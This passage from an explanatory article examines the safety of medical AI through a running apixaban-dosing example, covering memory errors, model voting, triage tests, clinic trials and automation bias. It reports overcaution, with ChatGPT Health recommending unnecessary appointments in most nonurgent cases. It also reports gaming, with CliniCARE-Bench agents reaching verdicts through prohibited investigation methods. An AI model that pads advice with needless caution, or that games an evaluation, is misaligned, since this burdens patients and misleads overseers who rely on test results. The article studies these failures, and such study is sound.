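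Checks help only if they detect real failures. MedAgentBench falsely reports success when an order is sent to the wrong address, which would make *c* zero for that error. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that test systems reject whatever the real server would reject. Retrying helps only when the model can produce a different result on the second attempt. In three of the referral tasks, Qwen placed the order in four runs, but in the fifth it wrote a malformed request and repeated the mistake when it retried.

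Even a successful retry can cause harm. If the server accepts the order for Mrs. Berger's apixaban but its reply gets lost, an agent that retries may order the drug twice. The agent should check whether the first order exists before sending another.

A wrong value is harder to catch than a rejected request. If the agent reads last year's creatinine, the calculator will still run and the order will still have a valid format, so every later check may pass. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that errors can spread this way when agents work through a fixed sequence of steps.

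### Review by other models

Developers can also have several models answer the same question, review one another's work or debate until they agree. Wang and colleagues write that this can combine different expertise and reduce bias, but that it takes more computation and is harder to coordinate. It works well only for errors that the models make independently of one another.

Suppose three models each get 10% of cases wrong and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in 2.8% of cases. Now suppose all three give the same wrong answer in 6% of cases, and their remaining errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong in about 6.5% of cases. Adding more models with the same weakness cannot bring that below 6%.

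In the revision of MedCalc-Bench, at least four of five copies of Gemini had to essentially agree on each new answer, yet physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 they checked. These were among the most disputed cases, so the error rate across the whole test was probably lower. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't catch the error when every copy misreads a scoring rule. Majority voting also barely helped in the pre-registered study by Eryılmaz and colleagues.

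A debate among models could produce better answers than a vote if one model presents evidence that leads the others to change their answers. But if all of them have learned the same wrong dose, discussion alone gives them no basis for correcting it, and their agreement may make the dose look better supported than it is.

A different model is more likely to notice an error than the one that made it, though the two may share much of their training text. While preparing the audit of MedCalc-Bench, Krohn-Grimberghe used several models to search the literature, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught invented references that more than one of the others had introduced. This anecdote doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that models from different companies can make the same kind of mistake.

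A check that uses different information is a stronger safeguard than another model's opinion. For Mrs. Berger, a simple program could apply the dosing rule in the labelling to her age, weight and creatinine, and reject 2.5 mg even if every model had agreed on it. The program would need the right creatinine value, so it should read today's result directly from the laboratory system instead of using the number the agent extracted.

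## What memory changes

Memory gives a language model information from earlier messages, visits or cases. With memory, Mrs. Berger may not have to describe her bleed at every visit, but an old mistake can also come back. In a 2025 test on hospital records, an agent completed 17% of its tasks correctly with a small, fixed memory, 39% when it also saved its own correct work, and 13% when it saved all its work, including its mistakes.

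### Three kinds of memory

| Kind | What the software stores | What it selects | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Every message | All of it, or the latest part if it is too long | The transcript, ending with the new message |
| Notes between sessions | Short statements written by the model, such as "takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day" | All the notes, or those that best match the new question | A list of notes before the new conversation |
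| An agent's past cases | Each task with the agent's steps and result | The few most similar tasks | Worked examples |

The software adds stored notes to the model's input, just as it adds a retrieved guideline, without changing the model's weights. Without the notes, the same model would answer as before. This makes a false note easier to remove than a false fact learned in training. But if the software leaves out a note's date and author, the model can't distinguish an old guess from a recent test result.

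### What memory can improve

Memory can supply facts that a patient forgets to mention. If Mrs. Berger asks what to take for a sore knee three months after her ulcer bled, a chatbot without memory might suggest ibuprofen, which could make the ulcer bleed again. A saved note about the ulcer could prevent that.

Memory also lets a system compare today's results with those from the last visit. Mayo Clinic Platform describes AMIE, a medical system designed to manage care over several visits, with one agent that talks to the patient and another that reasons about the encounter.

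Memory may also make answers more consistent. But in Nicholson's drift study, feeding earlier answers back at temperature zero reduced variation only slightly for GPT-4o mini and not for Llama. The second version of the MedAgentBench agent has a memory of earlier failures, but Chen, Postelnik and colleagues made other changes at the same time, so we can't tell from its success rate how much memory helped.

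### When facts arrive one at a time

Even the current conversation can make answers worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on 600 non-medical tasks, such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing. The models received each task either all in one message or piece by piece from a simulated user. In one arithmetic task, the simulated user first asked only how long Jay needed to get ready for a snowball fight, then later gave the number of snowballs he could make in an hour and the number that melted.

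Scores were 39% lower on average when the facts arrived piece by piece. When the same pieces arrived in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). In conversations, good runs scored 16% lower than they did on complete tasks, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Lowering the temperature to zero did not solve this. It cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete tasks, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversations.

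The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when the facts came over several messages. Repeating all the known facts in every message raised the lower score to 65.3%, and repeating them once at the end raised it to 76.6%. A doctor who has added facts over several messages may therefore get a better answer by starting a new conversation with a full summary.

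Medical tests show a similar drop. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations and tested 15 models on both versions. The models were much less accurate in the consultations, and their accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, even though they kept asking relevant questions. Resident physicians in matched simulations were nearly twice as accurate and needed fewer turns. *MTDiag* (2026) cites two earlier medical studies with the same pattern.

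These tests differ somewhat from Laban and Hayashi's because a model in a consultation has to ask for the facts, so it can also fail by asking the wrong questions. Models also do not always keep their first answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites research in which they abandoned correct early assessments in favor of later suggestions.

### One wrong diagnosis over three visits

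Saved notes can carry an error from one session into many later sessions. Suppose Mrs. Berger's clinic uses an assistant that saves a short note after each visit.

| Visit | Creatinine (mg/dL) | What the assistant concludes | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, just after the bleed | 1.4, up from 0.9 last year | She has chronic kidney disease | "Chronic kidney disease" |
| June | 0.9 | Her kidney disease is under control, but a lower apixaban dose is safer | "Kidney disease, apixaban reduced to 2.5 mg" |
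| September | 0.9 | Two earlier visits confirm the disease | "Long-standing kidney disease, continue 2.5 mg" |

The first conclusion is premature because blood loss can impair the kidneys for a short time, while chronic kidney disease lasts at least three months. The normal result in June should have overturned the diagnosis, but the assistant interprets it in light of the saved note. By September, the lower dose looks like further evidence of kidney disease, although it resulted from the mistake. Meanwhile, Mrs. Berger has had too little protection against a stroke.

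Copied notes mislead when they are counted as independent evidence. Suppose the chance of kidney disease is 20% before anyone reads the notes, and a note recording the diagnosis is four times as likely for a patient who has the disease as for one who doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one note raises the chance to 50%, and two independent notes raise it to 80%. But the June note only repeats the March note, so the chance should stay at 50%, and the normal creatinine results should then lower it considerably.

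False entries do get into notes. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes already in use, which write notes from consultations. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, with about 47 distinct errors in 33 consultations. One scribe turned Cetraben, a moisturizer, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. Another large group was invented details about the patient's identity. One note called a patient who gave his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". The scribes had no patient record to draw on, so the study shows how such errors arise but not how long they persist.

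### Agents that copy their past cases

An agent's store of past cases can spread an error from one patient to others. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions from hospital records. EHRAgent used GPT-4o mini and worked through 2,392 tasks, retrieving the four most similar past cases before each one.

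| What the memory contains | Accuracy | Cases stored at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 correct cases, with no additions | 16.9% | 100 |
| Those and every new case | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Those and new cases that a language model approves | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Those and new cases that match the known answer | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| The same, with rarely used and unhelpful cases deleted | 42.9% | 248 |

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which helps if the stored output is right and does harm if it is wrong. Known answers took the place of a human reviewer, so a hospital would have to check the agent's work to get the same benefit. The tasks were database questions about medical records, so the figures don't estimate how often an agent would repeat a wrong diagnosis.

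Xiong and colleagues also tested two non-medical agents. Storing every case reduced the success rate of a driving agent from 40.5% to 32.5%, but barely affected an agent that detects network attacks. The driving agent did better when the researchers replaced its stored outputs with correct ones, which is good evidence that the stored errors had worsened its performance.

Deleting a false rule may not be enough, because the agent can derive it again from records of what it did while following the rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. In Mrs. Berger's case, the clinic could delete "chronic kidney disease", but the agent might infer it again from the reduced apixaban dose when writing a new summary.

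The researchers compared several kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text. They used three models and updated the memories over ten rounds. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, agents succeeded in 53.5% of tasks when they stored only records of past attempts, and in 49.3% when they also stored rules derived from those records. They succeeded in 59.9% with a third design, which kept the records, wrote new guidance for each task when needed, and discarded it afterward. This design also learned which kind of guidance to write, so discarding the guidance may explain only part of the gain. Later rules were associated with earlier ones, which is consistent with later rules repeating earlier errors but doesn't prove it.

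### Long records and the wrong patient

A complete record helps only if the agent uses it properly. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little hormone because of a pituitary problem. It retrieved the relevant diagnosis, medicines and test results, but wrongly concluded that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased. It then recommended an unnecessary drug that could raise her blood pressure. This single case does not show how often such errors occur.

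*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patients' cases. The agents had to search each record and judge whether the care met a given standard. Scale Labs, which published the test, reports accuracy of 65.3% to 76.1%. Up to one in five correct verdicts relied on a method of investigation that the test's rules prohibited. Even with a longer record to search, every system gave a verdict more often than the evidence allowed.

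Using the wrong patient's record is even more dangerous. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a case, not involving AI, in which surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who shared another patient's name. About 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*. If Mrs. Berger has two records and the assistant reads only one, it may miss her ulcer.

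In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a preprint later published as *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity* (2026), Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice such errors. Six models had to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of emergency visits into patients' records. Each batch contained ten visits by one patient. In some batches, the researchers replaced one visit's header with another patient's, changed one digit of the record number, or altered the age. The agents could enter "UNKNOWN" if they were unsure.

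The models rarely flagged a mismatch across 1.2 million tool calls. GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never flagged the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The task was to copy codes, so an explicit instruction to check each patient's identity might have improved these results. The study still directly tests how one patient's diagnosis could end up in another's record.

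### Safeguards and their evidence

Each memory entry should state who recorded it, when, and on what evidence. With that information, the assistant could have seen in June that Mrs. Berger's kidney diagnosis rested on one blood test taken just after a bleed. Walsh and others proposed tracking where information in medical agents comes from in a 2026 workshop paper, but they only sketched a system for doing so.

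When a clinician rejects a diagnosis, the software should also find every later note and order that depended on it. Otherwise, a patient whose apixaban dose was lowered because of a kidney diagnosis would stay on the lower dose after that diagnosis was rejected. Tests by Wang and colleagues support keeping original records and discarding conclusions drawn from them, but their tasks were not medical.

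**Expiry.** Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that the agent rarely used, which cut the store from 1,012 cases to 302 without reducing accuracy. The same rule would be dangerous for facts about a patient, because a penicillin allergy may go unused for ten years and then matter a great deal. Expiry dates would have to depend on the type of fact, because a creatinine result becomes outdated while an allergy remains relevant until someone disproves it. The deletion tests did not examine such dates. Deletion also requires good judgment about which cases are unhelpful. When a language model made that choice, the network-security agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

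**Separation between patients.** A simple program could check that the record number and date of birth match before the agent reads or saves anything. It would catch the one-digit change that the models missed, but not a false entry already in the right patient's record. Klang and colleagues recommend explicit identity checks but did not test them in that study.

Indirect evidence supports giving each task its own context. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent that handled all tasks, including finding information and calculating doses, with a system that gave each task to a separate agent. As the number of tasks rose from 5 to 80, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% for the single agent and from 90.6% to 65.3% for the separate agents. The test measured accuracy under a heavy workload, not how often an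 agent confused two patients.

### Remembered details, bias and agreement

Saved personal details could make bias last longer. In *MedRoundsQA*, accuracy varied with the simulated patient's education, fluency and occupation, but each test covered only one consultation. If an assistant saves such details, they can affect advice at every later visit, even when the patient doesn't mention them again. A saved stigmatizing word such as "noncompliant" could have the same effect. A counterfactual test could measure this effect by changing one personal detail in the saved notes and comparing the advice.

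Memory could also make a model agree with a patient too readily. If the model has stored a note that Mrs. Berger dislikes taking apixaban, it might give her preference too much weight when she asks whether to stop, much as some models accepted false premises about drug names.

The software can also change the meaning of her statements when it shortens them. If she says she thinks apixaban caused her ulcer and the saved note reads "ulcer caused by apixaban", her opinion now looks like a medical finding. In MedMisBench, false statements misled models far more often when they imitated official documents than when they appeared as a patient's belief. Those tests did not involve memory, but they are a good reason for a saved note to keep the words "the patient thinks".

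## What risk remains in use

A wrong answer harms a patient only if nobody catches it and someone acts on it. Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain with all safeguards in place. It depends on how often the system is wrong, how serious its errors are, and how likely it is that nobody catches them in time.

### Errors that pass two checks

Suppose a chatbot gives a clinic 1,000 answers and 80 are wrong. An automatic filter stops half of the wrong ones, and a clinician catches 60% of the rest. The number that reach patients is

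1,000 × 0.08 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 16.

This assumes that the clinician catches the same share of the errors that pass the filter as of errors in general. But a filter tends to stop the errors that are easiest to spot. If the clinician catches only 30% of the errors that get through, 28 wrong answers reach patients.

If the chatbot recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for Mrs. Berger every time, a filter based on disagreement won't catch the error. Her doctor then sees a real tablet strength with a plausible reason for it, and may sign the prescription. A clinic that measured the 60% figure for its doctors on unfiltered answers would underestimate the risk.

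The total also doesn't show how severe the errors are. Suppose 20 of the 80 errors are severe. If the filter stops 10 of the 20 severe errors and 30 of the 60 minor ones, 16 errors reach patients, of which 4 are severe. If it stops only 5 of the severe errors but 35 of the minor ones, 16 still reach patients, but 6 are severe.

These figures are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own. A test on past cases gives a reliable error rate only if the product behaves the same way next time, but some small agents have filed different orders for identical inputs. When patients use a chatbot at home, no clinician checks its answers, so 40 errors would reach them with the filter and all 80 without it.

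### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's health questions, on January 7, 2026. One of its purposes is to advise users how urgently to see a clinician. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service from January 9 to 11, when it ran on a reasoning version of GPT-5-mini.

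The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one with findings such as laboratory results. They ran these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, other people's comments on the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance. In each of the 960 responses, the service had to assign one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct levels.

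NDTV accurately reported that the service under-triaged more than half of the simulated emergencies (33 of 64 responses, or 52%), but those responses covered only two scenarios. A supplementary test used four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 32 |
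| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 0 of 128 |

Across all six scenarios, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often real users get dangerous advice, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The asthma result is still alarming because the patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and the service nearly always told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one answer, it called his raised carbon dioxide an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but said this did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

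Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. A bleeding ulcer can pose this kind of danger, since Mrs. Berger may still feel well when her stools first turn black. The service was also overcautious in 65% of responses to nonurgent cases, usually recommending an unnecessary doctor's appointment, but it never sent these patients to the emergency department.

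Comments from friends and family, such as "my friend said it's nothing serious", had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where two neighboring levels of urgency were both acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment and in 8 of 240 without one. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) for shifts in either direction, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Some of the comments raised a false alarm instead of minimizing the symptoms.

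The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The paper's larger figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases. Of the 32 shifted recommendations, 30 were still clinically acceptable.

The service's crisis warnings were also unpredictable. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A suicide helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when normal laboratory results were added. Normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so a difficult medical judgment doesn't explain this failure. In ten of 14 suicide-related cases, the banner never appeared.

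The test had no follow-up questions and required the service to choose a single level of urgency. In an ordinary conversation, the service could have asked how the asthma was changing, or told the patient when to stop waiting and go to the hospital. OpenAI may also have changed the service since January. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a retest of a later version, so its current performance on these cases is unknown.

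### Patients on their own

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the service clear and complete descriptions, which patients often don't provide. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this problem at the University of Oxford. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, such controlled research shows that people leave out symptoms and misapply advice even when the chatbot is right.

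A model's accuracy on written cases can therefore overstate how safe it is for a person to use. Mrs. Berger might mention that she feels dizzy but not that her stools are black, because she doesn't know that it matters. The chatbot would then need to ask a better question. Or she might read that black stools need emergency care and decide to wait until morning. The chatbot's advice would be correct, but it would need to make the urgency clearer.

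Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that real users would probably get no better results than those in their test. That is plausible for patients who describe their symptoms badly, but a chatbot that asks good questions could do better in conversation than on a forced-choice test.

The harm can be serious. In 2025, doctors in the United States reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months, a change he made after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and needed hospital care.

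The case report establishes that the man had bromide poisoning and that he said a chatbot had influenced his decision. The doctors did not have his conversation, so the report can't establish what the chatbot told him. It may have recommended bromide as food, or named it as a chemical substitute for chloride in a different context. One case also can't show how often this happens, whether he would have found the same idea elsewhere, or how a current model would respond. The case is useful as a warning of a possible harm, which testers can look for by asking many models about salt substitutes in many ways.

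Stories of benefit have the same limits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician named Njeri credits an AI tool with helping her find a child's heart defect. She says she would otherwise have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but nobody can observe what she would have done without the tool. Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether such a tool prevents more harm than it causes.

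### Harmful advice and missing advice

Advice can harm a patient by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something necessary. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both, and a revised version includes models from 2026. Its 100 cases were based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a harmful act. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

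In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised canceling her next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction. That plan could have caused a worse reaction.

The study covered 20 language models and four medical products that retrieve documents before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions rather than harmful acts. The four medical products had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. The study did not check the products' citations, which may support only part of the advice.

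An omission is harder to notice than a dangerous recommendation because there is no statement for the reader to question. If a chatbot correctly tells Mrs. Berger's doctor when to restart apixaban but doesn't mention that she should avoid ibuprofen, the answer can look complete.

The benchmark probably overstates omissions somewhat. Its automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Wu and colleagues warn that the percentages are not rates of harm to real patients. The study measures what could happen if a doctor followed the answer exactly and added nothing.

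### Evidence of benefit in clinics

The largest early study of a language model in live care took place in Nairobi at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes. The tool showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care at Penda.

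Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published results imply these approximate error rates:

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | 35% | 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error | 57% | 49% |

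The clinicians' own error rates were high, so even an imperfect tool had room to help. The exact rates are uncertain because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze it and selected the raters. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

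A later randomized trial at Penda tested whether better decisions led to better health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported on 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Expert reviewers judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

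After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients were in the control group and 90 in the AI group. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

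The trial did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. Antibiotic costs were about $0.15 lower per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the study to the tool. That is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size could easily miss rare ones. If none of about 4,700 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be around 6 in 10,000.

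Language models may improve clinical notes without improving care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then compared the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

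The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients and said the feedback helped. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The model removed malaria tests that would have been negative but added unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anemia.

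This finding matters for the first Penda study, whose raters also saw only the notes. A model can help a clinician write a coherent plan based on an incomplete examination, and a reader of the notes can't tell what the clinician missed. The Nigerian study did not measure patients' health, because the physicians provided all the treatment. Its workers also had less training than physicians and saw some patients they would normally have referred, so the result may not apply to physicians.

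### Clinicians as the last check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. To measure it, researchers deliberately give some clinicians wrong advice and others none:

automation bias = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice.

If doctors choose the wrong apixaban dose in 10% of cases without advice and in 35% after a chatbot recommends it, automation bias accounts for the increase of 25 percentage points. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of automation bias among radiologists reading mammograms, and warn that more accurate systems could make the problem worse because doctors have less reason to check them. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria did not plant wrong advice, so they can't measure this increase, but they did record how clinicians responded to good and bad advice.

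In Nigeria, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. The workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The researchers had trained them to expect flawed advice and to adopt only what they agreed with.

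A clinician can catch most of a chatbot's errors just by rejecting most of its advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong, and a clinician ignores two-thirds of them at random. The clinician would stop about 53 of the wrong answers but also discard about 613 of the 920 right ones. A hospital therefore has to measure how much good advice its clinicians reject as well as how many errors they catch.

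In the randomized trial at Penda, clinicians went wrong more often by neglecting good advice than by following bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved safe and appropriate advice, even if they included all 82 of the other outputs.

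Doctors in the United States also often omitted appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still scored below leading models working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either did separately, so the doctors and the model must have missed different things. However, the scoring rewards complete written plans, which may favor a model over a busy doctor who writes only the essentials.

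Training can make clinicians respond to alerts more often. At the start of the first Penda study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alert. After Penda improved the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. But a target for resolving alerts also rewards clinicians for following the few that are wrong, so managers would need to reward justified refusals too.

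A different risk is that clinicians will take a green mark to mean "correct". Even when AI Consult's final verdict on treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. The signal was useful, but relying on green verdicts would have meant missing many errors.

Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacks and enough time to use it. Mrs. Berger's doctor can ask whether she has had black stools and check her creatinine in the lab system. If the doctor only reads the chatbot's summary and clicks "approve", the review adds little protection.

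### Perfection, a clinician or no care

Researchers disagree about how to judge the errors that remain. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a public service should be proven to handle emergencies safely before millions of people use it. They say no experienced clinician would have delayed care for the patients under-triaged in their study. But they did not test clinicians on the same cases, so the study doesn't show how many of them a doctor or telephone service would have missed.

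Testing a chatbot alone can't establish whether it is worse than the alternative, because existing services make mistakes too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British non-emergency health service. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. The symptom checker sent four and referred the fifth, a sudden eye condition that threatens sight, to a nurse by telephone. The nurse might have recognized the emergency, and five cases are too few to rank the services.

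Wu and colleagues compared the models they tested with doing nothing. Taking no action could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the models. This is a strong argument for using the models where patients would otherwise get no care. It is weaker for the cases in the study, because each patient already had a doctor who was seeking a specialist's advice and would still have done something without AI.

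A chatbot's effect also depends on what patients would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have an emergency at home, and a chatbot tells 48 of them to go to the hospital. If everyone follows its advice and 30 would have gone without it, 18 more people get urgent care. If 60 would have gone without it, 12 fewer do, because the chatbot has falsely reassured people who were right to worry. The same chatbot can therefore help patients who tend to wait too long and harm those who would have sought care.

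If a system replaces a clinician's decision, it should be compared with a clinician. If it only adds advice, as AI Consult does, the fair comparison is between clinicians with and without it, as in the trials at Penda. Demanding perfection would have ruled out a tool that reduced errors where they were common. But the remaining errors aren't all acceptable just because the total is lower. If a tool prevents 70 errors and causes 10 new ones, patients are better off on average, but 10 of them get wrong care they would otherwise have avoided.

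Some of those new errors are easy to prevent. A simple program can check Mrs. Berger's apixaban dose against the labelling, and a helpline banner can appear whenever someone mentions suicide. A developer who leaves out such a safeguard can't justify the resulting harm by pointing out that doctors make mistakes too.
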